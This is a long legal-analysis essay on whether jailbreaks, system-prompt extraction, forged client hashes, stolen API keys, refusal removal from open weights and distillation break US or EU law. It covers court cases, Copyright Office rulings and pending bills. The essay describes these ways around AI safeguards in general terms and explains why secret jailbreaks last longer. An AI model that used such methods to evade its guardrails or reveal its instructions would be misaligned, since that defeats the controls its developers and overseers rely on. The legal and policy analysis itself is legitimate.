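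Other exemptions last three years at a time. The Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office, takes evidence from the public and recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts them. People who want an exemption must show that the ban on circumvention probably stops them, or soon will stop them, from using works in ways that don't infringe copyright. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and the 2024 round produced more than two dozen. They include exemptions for unlocking a phone for another carrier, installing unapproved software on it, and doing good-faith security research.

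The Librarian of Congress can exempt only the act of circumvention, so a researcher may be allowed to bypass an access control even though nobody is allowed to sell her a tool for doing so. An exemption also does not release her from a contract or any other law.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI research

In the round that began in 2023, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters, who included academics and the bug-reporting company HackerOne, wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, meaning tests for discrimination, toxic answers and other harmful output. Opponents included the organisations behind the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared the exemption would extend to disc players with AI features.

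The Register recommended against the exemption on 18 October 2024, and the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She limited her analysis to hosted systems because the supporters' evidence of obstacles concerned only those systems.

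The Register gave two reasons for refusing. First, Section 1201 was not the researchers' obstacle. A company can close a researcher's account whatever copyright law allows, and an exemption would not reopen it. Second, the researchers did not seem to be circumventing anything in the legal sense. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

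According to the recommendation, a system that requires a password or an API key is a textbook access control, and hacking into it could break the law. But researchers who opened new accounts after a ban were using valid credentials. Most federal trial courts that have considered the point have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the person was not supposed to have them. One researcher banned by the image generator Midjourney opened two more accounts and finished his project, though Midjourney banned those accounts too.

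Rate limits fail the definition because they require a user to hold back requests rather than supply information. In the Register's view, a program that waits longer after each error is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this. Switching between IP addresses did not appear to be circumvention either. The Register cited a 2016 decision in which a court found that a website's block on certain internet providers did not effectively control access, because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

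The U.S. Copyright Office found that guardrails don't require anyone to supply a key, and that "a near infinite variety of prompts" will pass them. A jailbreak prompt is text that the system processes like any other. It may defeat a guardrail's purpose, but the evidence didn't show that it disabled or impaired the guardrail. The closest thing to traditional circumvention was an attack that adds strings of seemingly random characters to a request, and the Register of Copyrights doubted that even this qualified.

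This reasoning works better for the model as a whole than for particular things inside it. A guardrail does not control access to the model, because most prompts still get an answer. But it might still control access to one protected document that the model has been trained to withhold.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that the Register must consult, agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits. But it thought one such case would be circumvention: using a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message. NTIA supported the exemption partly for that reason.

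AI researchers therefore did not get the exemption, but the Register's view gives them a useful argument, although it does not bind courts and she repeatedly called the evidence before her thin. She also argued that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that everyone outside it was breaking the law. Cohen, in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, written for HackerOne, welcomes the clearer position on jailbreak prompts and new accounts but says researchers are still in a legal grey area. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that they still have no safe harbour, and that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

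The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that the Office issued its proposed rule for the next set of exemptions on 28 October 2026. The Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions, and has grouped requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. The three rounds of comments close on 7 December 2026, 22 February 2027 and 22 March 2027. Renewal does not help the 2024 petition, because the Librarian never granted the exemption it sought. A new exemption would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

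An applicant for such an exemption would need better evidence that Section 1201 had stopped someone's research. She might also face an objection that the Register raised but did not decide. Past exemptions covered works and devices that people had lawfully acquired or accessed, whereas this one would allow circumvention on other people's servers. The Register had "significant reservations" about that, partly because the provider would have to pay for the computing that uninvited researchers used.

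### Seven ways past an AI restriction

The table applies the elements of Section 1201 to seven things that outside developers do. An act that Section 1201 doesn't cover may still break a contract or a computer-misuse law.

| What the outsider does | Is it circumvention? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a jailbreak prompt | Probably not | The guardrail does not ask for a key, and the prompt is ordinary input |
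| Opens a new account after a ban | Probably not | The new credential is valid |
| Trains the refusals out of open weights | Almost certainly not | She already has the weights |
| Uses a stolen API key | Not in most courts | The key is valid, although she has no right to it |
| Forges the hash that identifies a client | Unclear | The hash works like a key but may not guard a copyrighted work |
| Tricks a model into revealing its system prompt | Disputed | The text may be copyrighted, but a refusal may not be an access control |
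| Decrypts a model file from a phone | Yes, if the file contains a copyrighted work | The law names decryption explicitly |

An open-weight model's refusals do not control access to anything, because the developer has already given everyone the weights. When the Copyright Office considered fine-tuning, it added as a further reason that customers who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes sometimes weaken its refusals by accident, which an access control would not normally allow. The same reasoning suggests that an automated tool for removing refusals is not an illegal circumvention tool.

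A stolen API key is a harder case, because the thief gets through a genuine access control. The Office's guide gives "bypassing the password protection on a music streaming service" as an example of what the law forbids. But most courts distinguish between bypassing an access control and getting through it with someone else's credentials. On their view, the control has worked as designed, and the wrongdoing is in how the person got the credentials. A federal court in California disagreed in 2010 and held that unauthorised use of a password can be circumvention.

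Microsoft made a claim of this kind in a lawsuit filed in Virginia in December 2024 over its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. It alleged that a group had stolen API keys from paying customers and sold access to the service, along with software that helped buyers get past its guardrails and make harmful images. Two months later it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The court let Microsoft seize a website at the start of the case, before the defendants had any chance to respond, so the order is weak evidence that a stolen key, or software built around one, violates Section 1201. Microsoft also brought computer-misuse and other claims, which don't depend on that question.

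### The forged client hash

The hash that Claude Code attaches to its requests looks more like an access control in the legal sense than a guardrail does. The server expects the hash, and Anthropic intends only its own client to supply it. The cases about borrowed passwords don't quite fit an outsider who works out how to generate the hash, because that person isn't using a credential that Anthropic issued to anyone.

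The closest precedents involve the games company Blizzard. Its games and its online service, Battle.net, used what the court called a secret handshake to check that a player's copy was genuine. Volunteers reverse engineered the handshake and wrote a free server that let people play without Battle.net. In 2005 an appeals court held that they had circumvented an access control. The interoperability exception did not protect them, because their server also let people play pirated copies.

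Blizzard won part of a second case in 2010, against the seller of a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. Blizzard used software called Warden to detect such programs and cut them off from its servers. The court held that Warden controlled access to the live game world, which players could experience only while connected to the server, but not to the game's code, which was already on the player's disk.

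Anthropic would have trouble with both halves of that ruling. Claude Code is on the customer's machine, so the hash does not control access to it. Blizzard's artists and writers created the game world, but the model's answers that Anthropic's server supplies may lack the human author that US copyright requires. Anthropic could argue that the hash controls access to the copyrighted software on its servers. But the U.S. Copyright Office doubted that customers of a hosted service access the model itself, and those customers don't receive a copy of the server's code.

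A harness maker would also have a better interoperability defence than Blizzard's opponents. She lawfully obtained Claude Code and studied it so her own program could exchange information with Anthropic's servers. Her users pay for their subscriptions, so she is not helping anyone run a pirated copy. The weak point in her defence is that the exception was written for programs, not for discounts on services, and Anthropic objects to the use of its service at a subscription price.

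### The system prompt

A system prompt is easier to treat as a copyrighted work than a model's ordinary answers are, because people usually write it and it can run to thousands of words. The dispute is over whether a model's trained refusal to reveal the prompt counts as an access control.

NTIA argues that the model would not disclose the text in the ordinary course of its operation, so a prompt that makes it do so bypasses a technological measure. But the law describes a measure that gives access when someone supplies the right information with the owner's authority. A trained refusal is supposed to turn away every customer, whatever she types, and a developer who wants to read the text opens her own file instead of asking the model. NTIA could reply that a measure that admits no one restricts access even more effectively, but the definition was written for measures that let authorized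 people in.

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool that answers doctors' medical questions, sued on this theory in Massachusetts in February 2025. It accused a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, of getting into the service with another health professional's identification number, then prompting the tool to reveal its system prompt. Most courts would treat the borrowed number like a borrowed password, but NTIA and the Register disagreed about prompting of this kind. OpenEvidence also made claims that don't depend on Section 1201, including theft of trade secrets, so a court could decide the case without ruling on whether a refusal counts as an access control.

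### Whether anyone owns the copyright in weights

The encrypted model file on a phone meets two of the three requirements with little dispute. Encryption is an access control, and a person who decrypts the file without permission has circumvented it. Copying the weights from memory after the app has decrypted them might be nearly equivalent, since the law also forbids avoiding an access control. Whether either act breaks the law then depends on whether the file contains a copyrighted work.

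The U.S. Copyright Office noted in 2024 that the copyright status of generative AI models "has not been conclusively determined". Developers who claim copyright can point out that people choose the training data, design the network and decide how to train it. Weights also arguably fit the law's broad definition of a computer program, which is a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses directly or indirectly to bring about a result. In 2023, Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA when it asked GitHub to remove a program for downloading the leaked weights.

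The argument against copyright in model weights is that no person writes them. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors, and no engineer chooses or could predict their values. In 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author. The engineers' choices may be creative, but they concern a method, which copyright does not protect. The weights are also valuable for their function rather than for any expression. For bare weights, the argument against copyright looks stronger than the argument for it, though no US court has settled the question.

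If weights have no copyright, Section 1201 does not protect a lock that guards only weights. A developer could gain that protection by encrypting the weights together with ordinary program code, which clearly has copyright. Anyone who decrypted the package would then gain access to a protected work, even if they wanted only the weights. A court might object that the developer included the code only to gain that protection, much as the court in Lexmark's case refused to let the printer company use copyright to control the toner market.

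The safety rule files that BlueFalconHD decrypted from Apple's software raise a similar problem. A list of banned words may be too simple for copyright protection, but a long set of rules that people selected and arranged might qualify. If it does, decrypting it looks like circumvention unless an exemption applies. The exemption for good-faith security research might apply, but it is uncertain whether a filter that misses an offensive phrase has a security flaw. NTIA asked the Register to interpret that exemption to cover some AI trustworthiness research, and she declined.

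Copyright in weights matters a great deal for open-weight models and less for hosted ones, whose customers never handle the weights. A developer that owns the copyright can sue anyone who copies open weights in breach of the licence, including people who never agreed to it. Without copyright, the developer has to rely mainly on its contract with whoever downloaded the file first.

### YouTube's rolling cipher

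Courts may widen what counts as an access control in cases unrelated to guardrails. Several of these cases concern YouTube, which lets anyone watch its public videos but does not want people to download them. To receive a video file, the viewer's browser must correctly transform a piece of code, using a method that YouTube keeps changing, known as the rolling cipher. Programs that download videos perform the same transformation.

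A person who gets past the cipher to save a video violates Section 1201 if the cipher is an access control, perhaps even when the copying is fair use. If it is a copy control, she has not violated Section 1201, though she may have infringed copyright. The argument for calling it a copy control is that everyone already has access to the video, while the opposing argument is that viewers have access only to the stream and the downloadable file is something separate.

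Yout, a company whose service saves videos from YouTube, asked a federal court in Connecticut to declare that it was not circumventing anything. The judge dismissed the case in 2022 because Yout had not plausibly shown that YouTube's cipher failed to control access. Yout appealed. In Cordova v. Huneault, a YouTuber sued another who had used his clips in critical videos, alleging that the defendant had bypassed the cipher to download them. Early in 2026, a magistrate judge in California let the circumvention claim proceed. The ruling established only that the claim was plausible, but it came from a court that hears many cases against technology companies.

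In September 2025, Universal Music and other record labels made the same argument against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. They added a claim to their suit that Suno had obtained training recordings by getting past the cipher. Suno asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that a measure against downloading a song that anyone may hear is only a copy control. If the labels are right, their claim could survive even if a court decides that training on the songs is fair use.

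Website owners are trying to extend the idea of an access control to measures that block automated visitors. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 for getting past SearchGuard, a system that gives each visitor's browser a small challenge that automated programs usually cannot solve at scale. SerpApi replied that it supplies only information anyone can see without signing in. McCarthy calls SearchGuard a "traffic-cop" because it manages how and how often people reach a page, not whether they may see its contents. He warns that if SearchGuard counts as an access control, any website could add a trivial obstacle and use federal law against anyone who gets past it.

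At least one court has limited what counts as circumvention. That same month, a federal judge in New York dismissed a circumvention claim that the publisher Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI for ignoring robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask automated programs to stay away. The judge compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Robots.txt only makes a request, whereas SearchGuard and the rolling cipher at least require a visitor's software to do something before it gets through.

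These cases matter most for client checks. Anthropic lets subscribers use Claude only through approved programs, just as YouTube lets viewers watch videos only through its player. If courts accept that a copyright owner can control access to a work by restricting how people reach it, forging the hash becomes much easier to describe as circumvention. Anthropic would still have to identify a copyrighted work that the check protects, which YouTube and the record labels can easily do.

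A broad definition of circumvention would help AI companies against people who forge client hashes or extract system prompts, but it would also expose them to claims from the owners of the material they collect for training. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits in that month, so for many of these companies the claims would probably cost more than the forgery and extraction.

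### The European rule

A 2001 European Union directive covers most works, including films, music and text. It requires member states to forbid circumvention of both copy controls and access controls, so it matters much less there which kind the rolling cipher is. In 2023 a regional court in Hamburg held that the cipher was an effective protection measure, in a case against a company that had hosted a downloading program's website.

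A separate, narrower directive covers computer programs. It targets people who distribute, or keep for commercial use, tools whose only intended purpose is to get round a program's protection. It does not require member states to forbid the act of circumvention itself. A European who decrypted a phone's model file for her own use could therefore be better off if a court treated the weights as a program rather than as another kind of work.

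European law also gives harness makers more freedom. A lawful user may decompile a program, or turn it back into readable code, when this is necessary to make her own program work with it, and a licence cannot take that right away. In Blizzard's 2005 case, by contrast, the US court enforced licence terms that banned reverse engineering. In a 2014 case about Nintendo's consoles, the EU's highest court ruled that the law protects only measures that aim to prevent unauthorised use of copyrighted works and go no further than necessary. A client check that exists to enforce a subscription price would probably fail the first of these requirements.

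## Contracts, computer-misuse law and export controls

A researcher who opens a new account after a ban almost certainly breaks the provider's terms of service and may break the federal law against hacking, but she probably doesn't violate Section 1201. Companies and governments have several legal tools besides copyright, and each applies to different people.

### Terms of service

Everyone who opens an account with OpenAI or Anthropic agrees by contract not to reverse engineer the company's services or use its models' answers to build competing models. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also explicitly banned subscription logins in unapproved clients.

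To win a lawsuit over such a term, the company has to show that the customer agreed to it, broke it and caused a loss. Courts normally award only enough money to cover the loss, which may be small or hard to prove. For example, a subscriber who ran OpenCode used computing that she could also have used in Claude Code for the same monthly price. Companies therefore usually enforce their terms by closing the account, which doesn't require a court.

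A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a laboratory that buys logs from someone else's customer hasn't broken one. Federal copyright law can also override a contract term that restricts copying, which McCarthy says often happens to websites' terms of use. In 2024 a federal judge in California relied partly on this rule when dismissing claims by the social network X against a company that collected its public posts. A distiller could make the same argument about answers that nobody owns, though a model's answers to paying customers, unlike posts on X, are not public.

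### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, forbids people to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what their authorization covers. It is a criminal law, but victims can also sue for compensation and an injunction. A company that sues usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

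The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to see the record, whatever his motive. It likened access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a written policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can. On this reasoning, a paying customer who jailbreaks a model has authorized access, but someone using a stolen API key does not.

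A second case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, concerned web pages that anyone can see without a password. The start-up hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of them to employers, and LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after *Van Buren*. It held that collecting such pages probably does not violate the Act. This gives little help to people who want to get round limits on AI models, which mostly require an account. The trial court still found later that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used false profiles, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

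A user's permission may not be enough to authorize access if the platform objects. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power Ventures, whose service let people manage several social networks in one place. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that Facebook could revoke Power's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords, and that Power broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter.

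The same court took a different view of software that customers run themselves. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and bar them from customers' accounts. Amazon said that Comet entered accounts without identifying itself and that Amazon could not tell it from a human shopper. In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August because it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

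The ruling should help the makers of outside harnesses. OpenCode runs on the customer's machine and uses her login, so on the court's reasoning the customer, not OpenCode's makers, accesses Anthropic's servers. The ruling helps transfer stations less, because they send requests from their own machines through their own accounts. It is provisional, since the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service.

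### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. To win under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must also prove that the defendant took, disclosed or used the secret improperly, for instance through theft, bribery or deception. A court can order the defendant to stop and to pay damages based on the owner's losses or the defendant's gains. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount.

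A hosted model's weights fit the definition well, but published weights don't fit it at all. The hash in Claude Code is a weaker case because the Act does not treat reverse engineering as improper, although Anthropic could argue that its contract forbade it.

Distillation is harder to classify, because a provider willingly sends each answer to the account that asked for it. But a federal appeals court held in 2020 that a rival could steal a trade secret by using a bot to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could argue that millions of answers reveal something that one does not, and that using false accounts was deceptive. No court appears to have ruled on this argument in a case about an AI model.

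In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) doubts that either the CFAA or trade-secret law is enough against coordinated campaigns linked to a foreign state. Even a company that won in an American court might never collect from a defendant in Beijing.

### Export controls and sanctions

The US government can act against a foreign company without suing it. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. A supplier typically needs a licence to sell a listed company anything that US export rules cover, and the department refuses by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Sanctions can go further and freeze a company's American assets. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the Washington think tank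 IAPS, notes that the government could already use the Entity List and a 2022 law on intellectual-property theft against distillers.

The administration has so far been reluctant to add Chinese AI developers to the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. As of mid-October, it had listed no Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, and American agencies still accused it of distillation afterwards.

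Under a broader rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States need a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Some operators that already rent out this much have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. One source said that Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power abroad, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all of that overseas capacity.

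The computing rule applies whether or not a company distils, so it gives companies no reason to stop. It may make distillation more attractive, because training on another model's answers saves some of the computing power that the rule makes scarce. The Entity List could change a laboratory's behaviour, but only if the laboratory believed that stopping would keep it off the list or get it removed.

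### The bills against distillation

The most developed proposal to punish distillers is the US House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced on 15 April. As introduced, it would give the government 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had carried out "model extraction attacks", and the State Department would publish their names. A committee would vote on whether to add later attackers to the Entity List, and the president could block the property of any organisation the government identified. The bill also covers businesses, such as the transfer stations, that sell accounts to people in places where the provider doesn't offer its service.

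The bill counts training on a closed model's answers as an attack if someone evades access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks a term that specifically bans such training. Under the third condition, a French university laboratory that used Claude's answers to train a small competing model could count as an attacker, even if it used a single account opened honestly. Maldonado objects that private contracts vary and change often, so federal sanctions should not depend on them. She would require both account fraud and systematic extraction. She also wants a public summary of the evidence for each listing, because the government would probably rely on what AI companies told it.

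Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends making the bill's sanctions optional, since the president could withhold them if a laboratory agreed to stop. But the administration already had discretion over DeepSeek and chose not to act. The article also takes seriously the industry's complaint about the burden on cloud companies, which would have to screen customers for links to listed laboratories.

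The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, but it was still not law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In early December, leaders of both chambers cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not mention the distillation bill among them, though it could still be in the final text. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

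A Senate bill from August, the BLADE Act, also starts with a public list of distillers. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Treasury departments would then be responsible for imposing export controls and financial sanctions on them. Bill Hagerty of Tennessee introduced the bill with support from both parties.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced in the House in October, would give NIST, the federal standards agency, 180 days to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. It contains no punishments. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson (2026) reports Harrigan's argument that China can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost by copying them. Johnson notes that NIST would first have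 to distinguish attacks from the ordinary sharing among open models. The bill has gone to the House science committee (*US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, The Korea Times, 2026). Voluntary standards can't deter distillers, but they could help smaller providers that lack their own security teams to detect them.

### What happened after legal action

For more than 25 years, lawyers have pursued people who get round digital restrictions, with mixed results. In one of the clearest recent cases, Nintendo sued the American company behind Yuzu, a program that let people play Nintendo Switch games on a PC. The suit was filed in February 2024, and a week later the company agreed to pay $2.4 million and shut the project down. The payment equalled more than six years of the project's income from supporters, which Nintendo put at about $30,000 a month. Other developers kept working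 from copies of the code, and in May Nintendo had GitHub remove more than 8,500 copies.

| Target of legal action | Could the other side find them? | What they did | What happened to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2600* magazine, which posted DeCSS | Yes, in the US | Fought, lost and removed it | Copies spread widely |
| Makers of Yuzu | Yes, in the US | Settled within about a week | Others continued the work |
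| Lead developer of Ryujinx, another Switch emulator | Yes, in Brazil | Stopped after Nintendo approached him | Others continued the work |
| OpenCode | Yes | Removed the Claude login | Copies with the login appeared within hours |
| Group behind the Denuvo bypasses | Apparently not | Disbanded after Irdeto sued someone else | The group stopped making bypasses |
| Perplexity | Yes, in the US | Fought and got the injunction cancelled | No injunction remains |

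Whether developers give in to legal pressure seems to depend less on their nationality than on whether the other side can find them and what they have to lose. Small projects run by identifiable developers with assets have tended to comply, though Perplexity, a larger company, could afford to fight. Some anonymous or foreign developers have also stopped. Ryujinx's developer lived in Brazil and used a pseudonym, but he stopped after Nintendo contacted him. The Denuvo group stopped although nobody had publicly named its members. But Norwegian courts twice acquitted Jon Lech Johansen over DeCSS.

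One developer's compliance also doesn't take the tool out of circulation. How much it slows other people depends on how much maintenance the tool needs. DeCSS needed almost none, because studios could not change the encryption on discs already sold. An open-weight model with its refusals removed also needs almost none. A forged client hash needs updating whenever the provider changes the check, so losing a good maintainer could hurt its users more. But when OpenCode removed its login, other developers replaced it almost at once.

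The Chinese laboratories can be identified and have assets, but they don't appear to fear American courts. Anthropic's public accusations in February and the White House memo in April don't seem to have stopped them. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, compared with 16 million in February, though it may have got better at finding them. The Business Times' sources say that technical safeguards slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, and that Moonshot responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

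All of this is weak evidence about deterrence. The table lists a handful of well-known disputes, and nobody can say what would have happened without the legal action. News coverage rarely includes developers who quit after a legal letter, and it misses people who never started because they feared a lawsuit. A proper test would compare similar tools whose makers did and did not face legal threats, and count how many people used each afterwards.

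### The case against stronger law

Critics argue that these laws stop the wrong people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that filed a brief in Perplexity's case, called the Ninth Circuit's ruling a "commonsense technical interpretation" of the CFAA. The EFF has long wanted courts to limit the Act to actual break-ins, so that a company can't turn its terms of service into criminal law.

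Broad laws are a particular worry for security researchers because publishing their findings exposes them to legal threats that people who break protections in private can more easily avoid. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a paper about weaknesses in a music-protection scheme after the recording industry threatened legal action. They presented it months later, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had helped them sue.

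Cory Doctorow, a novelist who has campaigned against digital locks for decades, says that new companies used to compete with a dominant company by making products that worked with its product without permission. For instance, Facebook gave people a tool that fetched their messages from MySpace, then sued Power Ventures for doing something similar with Facebook. In Doctorow's view, companies combine copyright, computer-misuse law and contracts to outlaw whatever threatens their profits. He has borrowed the phrase "felony contempt of business model" to describe this, and would presumably see the fight over outside harnesses the same way.

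In *Unbalanced Interests*, a report for New York University's Engelberg Center, Weinberg objects to the burden of requesting exemptions from Section 1201's ban on circumvention. In the last full round, 96 parties submitted over 1,000 pages, mostly to get permission for things that copyright law already allowed. Supporters and opponents of a single exemption, for film clips in documentaries and similar works, filed more than 1,200 pages between 2010 and 2021. Weinberg found only 12 lawsuits with a meaningful connection to the ban in the previous three-year period. Five came from one maker of design software, and all 12 also included ordinary copyright claims. He concludes that Congress should consider reforming or abolishing the ban.

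The small number of lawsuits doesn't prove that the ban achieves little, because a ban that scared everyone into obeying would also lead to few lawsuits. But the same fear would stop lawful research, which supports part of Weinberg's complaint.

Providers answer that technical defences aren't enough. Anthropic said in February that no company could stop distillation alone, and that distilled models would probably lack the original's safeguards. On competition, it can point out that any harness may use Claude at API prices. Doctorow's argument is stronger against terms that ban competing models altogether, since customers can't pay extra for permission to build one.

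### A safe harbour for AI researchers

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts, and an independent body, such as a university, would vet applicants or review disputed bans. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

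The second promise matters more because researchers lose their accounts far more often than they end up in court. The US Justice Department has also told prosecutors since 2022 not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it isn't clear whether it covers tests for biased or toxic answers.

Providers have good reason to be careful with the second promise. Fraudsters have already exploited Anthropic's programme for security researchers, and a transfer station would pay well for an account that the provider had agreed not to close. Vetting reduces that risk, but it takes time and lets the provider recognise the people who are testing it. A provider could also limit the risk by capping each protected account's usage. A few thousand requests are often enough to demonstrate a jailbreak but far too few for a campaign like MiniMax's.

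## Does every digital restriction fall? The argument, premise by premise

Many programmers believe that every digital restriction is soon broken, so building one wastes money. DVDs, the first iPhone and Claude Code's client check all seem to support this belief. There is also a good argument for it, and two writers had worked out most of that argument by 2004.

In *CRYPTO-GRAM, May 15, 2001*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compared copy protection with a safe. A safe that keeps out 99.9% of burglars is good, because a burglar who can open it will rarely come along. But a copy lock that keeps out 99.9% of users is nearly worthless, because one user who breaks it can write a program that lets everyone else break it without any skill. If a million people own the locked product, about 1,000 of them are able to break the lock themselves.

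In his 2004 *Microsoft Research DRM Talk*, Cory Doctorow (2008) explained why somebody can always break a copy lock. In ordinary encryption, Alice sends Bob a message, and Carol, who intercepts it, can't read it without the key. When Alice sells Bob a DVD, she has to give him the key so he can watch it, but he is also the person she wants to stop from copying it.

The full argument adds a point that people often make about attack and defence in general:

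1. Whoever holds the locked thing can study and alter it.
2. Once one person breaks the lock, everyone can copy the break at almost no cost.
3. The owner can't undo the break.
4. The attacker needs only one success, while the defender has to stop every try.
5. Restrictions therefore fall too soon to be worth having.

Neither writer applied this argument to everything digital. Schneier was writing about copy protection and, in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* (Schneier on Security), about programs that a company relies on to control what people do on their own computers. Doctorow's explanation implies that some restrictions hold, since ordinary encryption keeps Carol out because she never gets the key. Whether the argument works against a restriction on an AI model depends largely on whether the outsider is in Bob's position or Carol's.

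### Holding the locked thing

Someone who buys a DVD or a PC game is in Bob's position. Everything she needs is on her own machine, and she can work on it for as long as she likes without anyone noticing. Someone who downloads open weights has an even easier task, because the developer hasn't hidden anything, as the makers of DVD players tried to do with the key.

A phone is harder to study, because its security chip can hold keys that the owner can't read. Schneier thought that decrypting in secure hardware might slow professionals down by a few years, and that a software version would fall within weeks. The Xbox One lasted longer than he expected hardware to, though perhaps partly because few people attacked it.

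When an AI provider checks which client a request comes from, the customer has the client but not the model. She can get in by copying whatever the client sends, but she can't alter the server, which may later reject the same requests.

The user of a hosted model is much closer to Carol's position, because she can only send text and look at what comes back. Her position differs from Carol's in that the provider wants to answer most of her requests, and she can learn something from every refusal.

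Companies moved restrictions onto their own machines long before they sold AI models. The Schneier on Security essay describes how designers of online games tried for years to stop players from running programs that aimed and fired for them, but hackers beat every trick. Some game companies gave up and allowed the programs in certain tournaments. In others, they held the final rounds live at trade shows, where players had to use computers that the company trusted. Similarly, every customer of a hosted AI model must always use it through computers that the company trusts.

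### Copying a break, and undoing it

The much-discussed Darknet paper, by Microsoft researchers, argued that no copy lock could keep even one unprotected copy from escaping. The technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker calls this the "break once, infringe anywhere" model and says independent security experts had already agreed on it for a few years.

The model fits films and open weights best. Most people who want an unlocked film can download a copy that someone else has unlocked, and people who want an AI model without refusals can download one whose refusals have already been removed. A cracked PC game spreads just as easily, but cracking one game doesn't unlock the next. On phones, a software break works only on vulnerable versions, and a break that requires opening the case has to be repeated on every phone by someone with the right equipment.

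A jailbreak for a hosted model is even easier to copy than a film, since it may be one paragraph of text. But it has to get past the provider's servers every time someone uses it, and the provider is more likely to fix it early if many people use it. An attacker who wants a jailbreak to keep working therefore has a reason to keep it secret. This considerably weakens Schneier's comparison with the safe, which depends on a few skilled people sharing their methods with everyone else.

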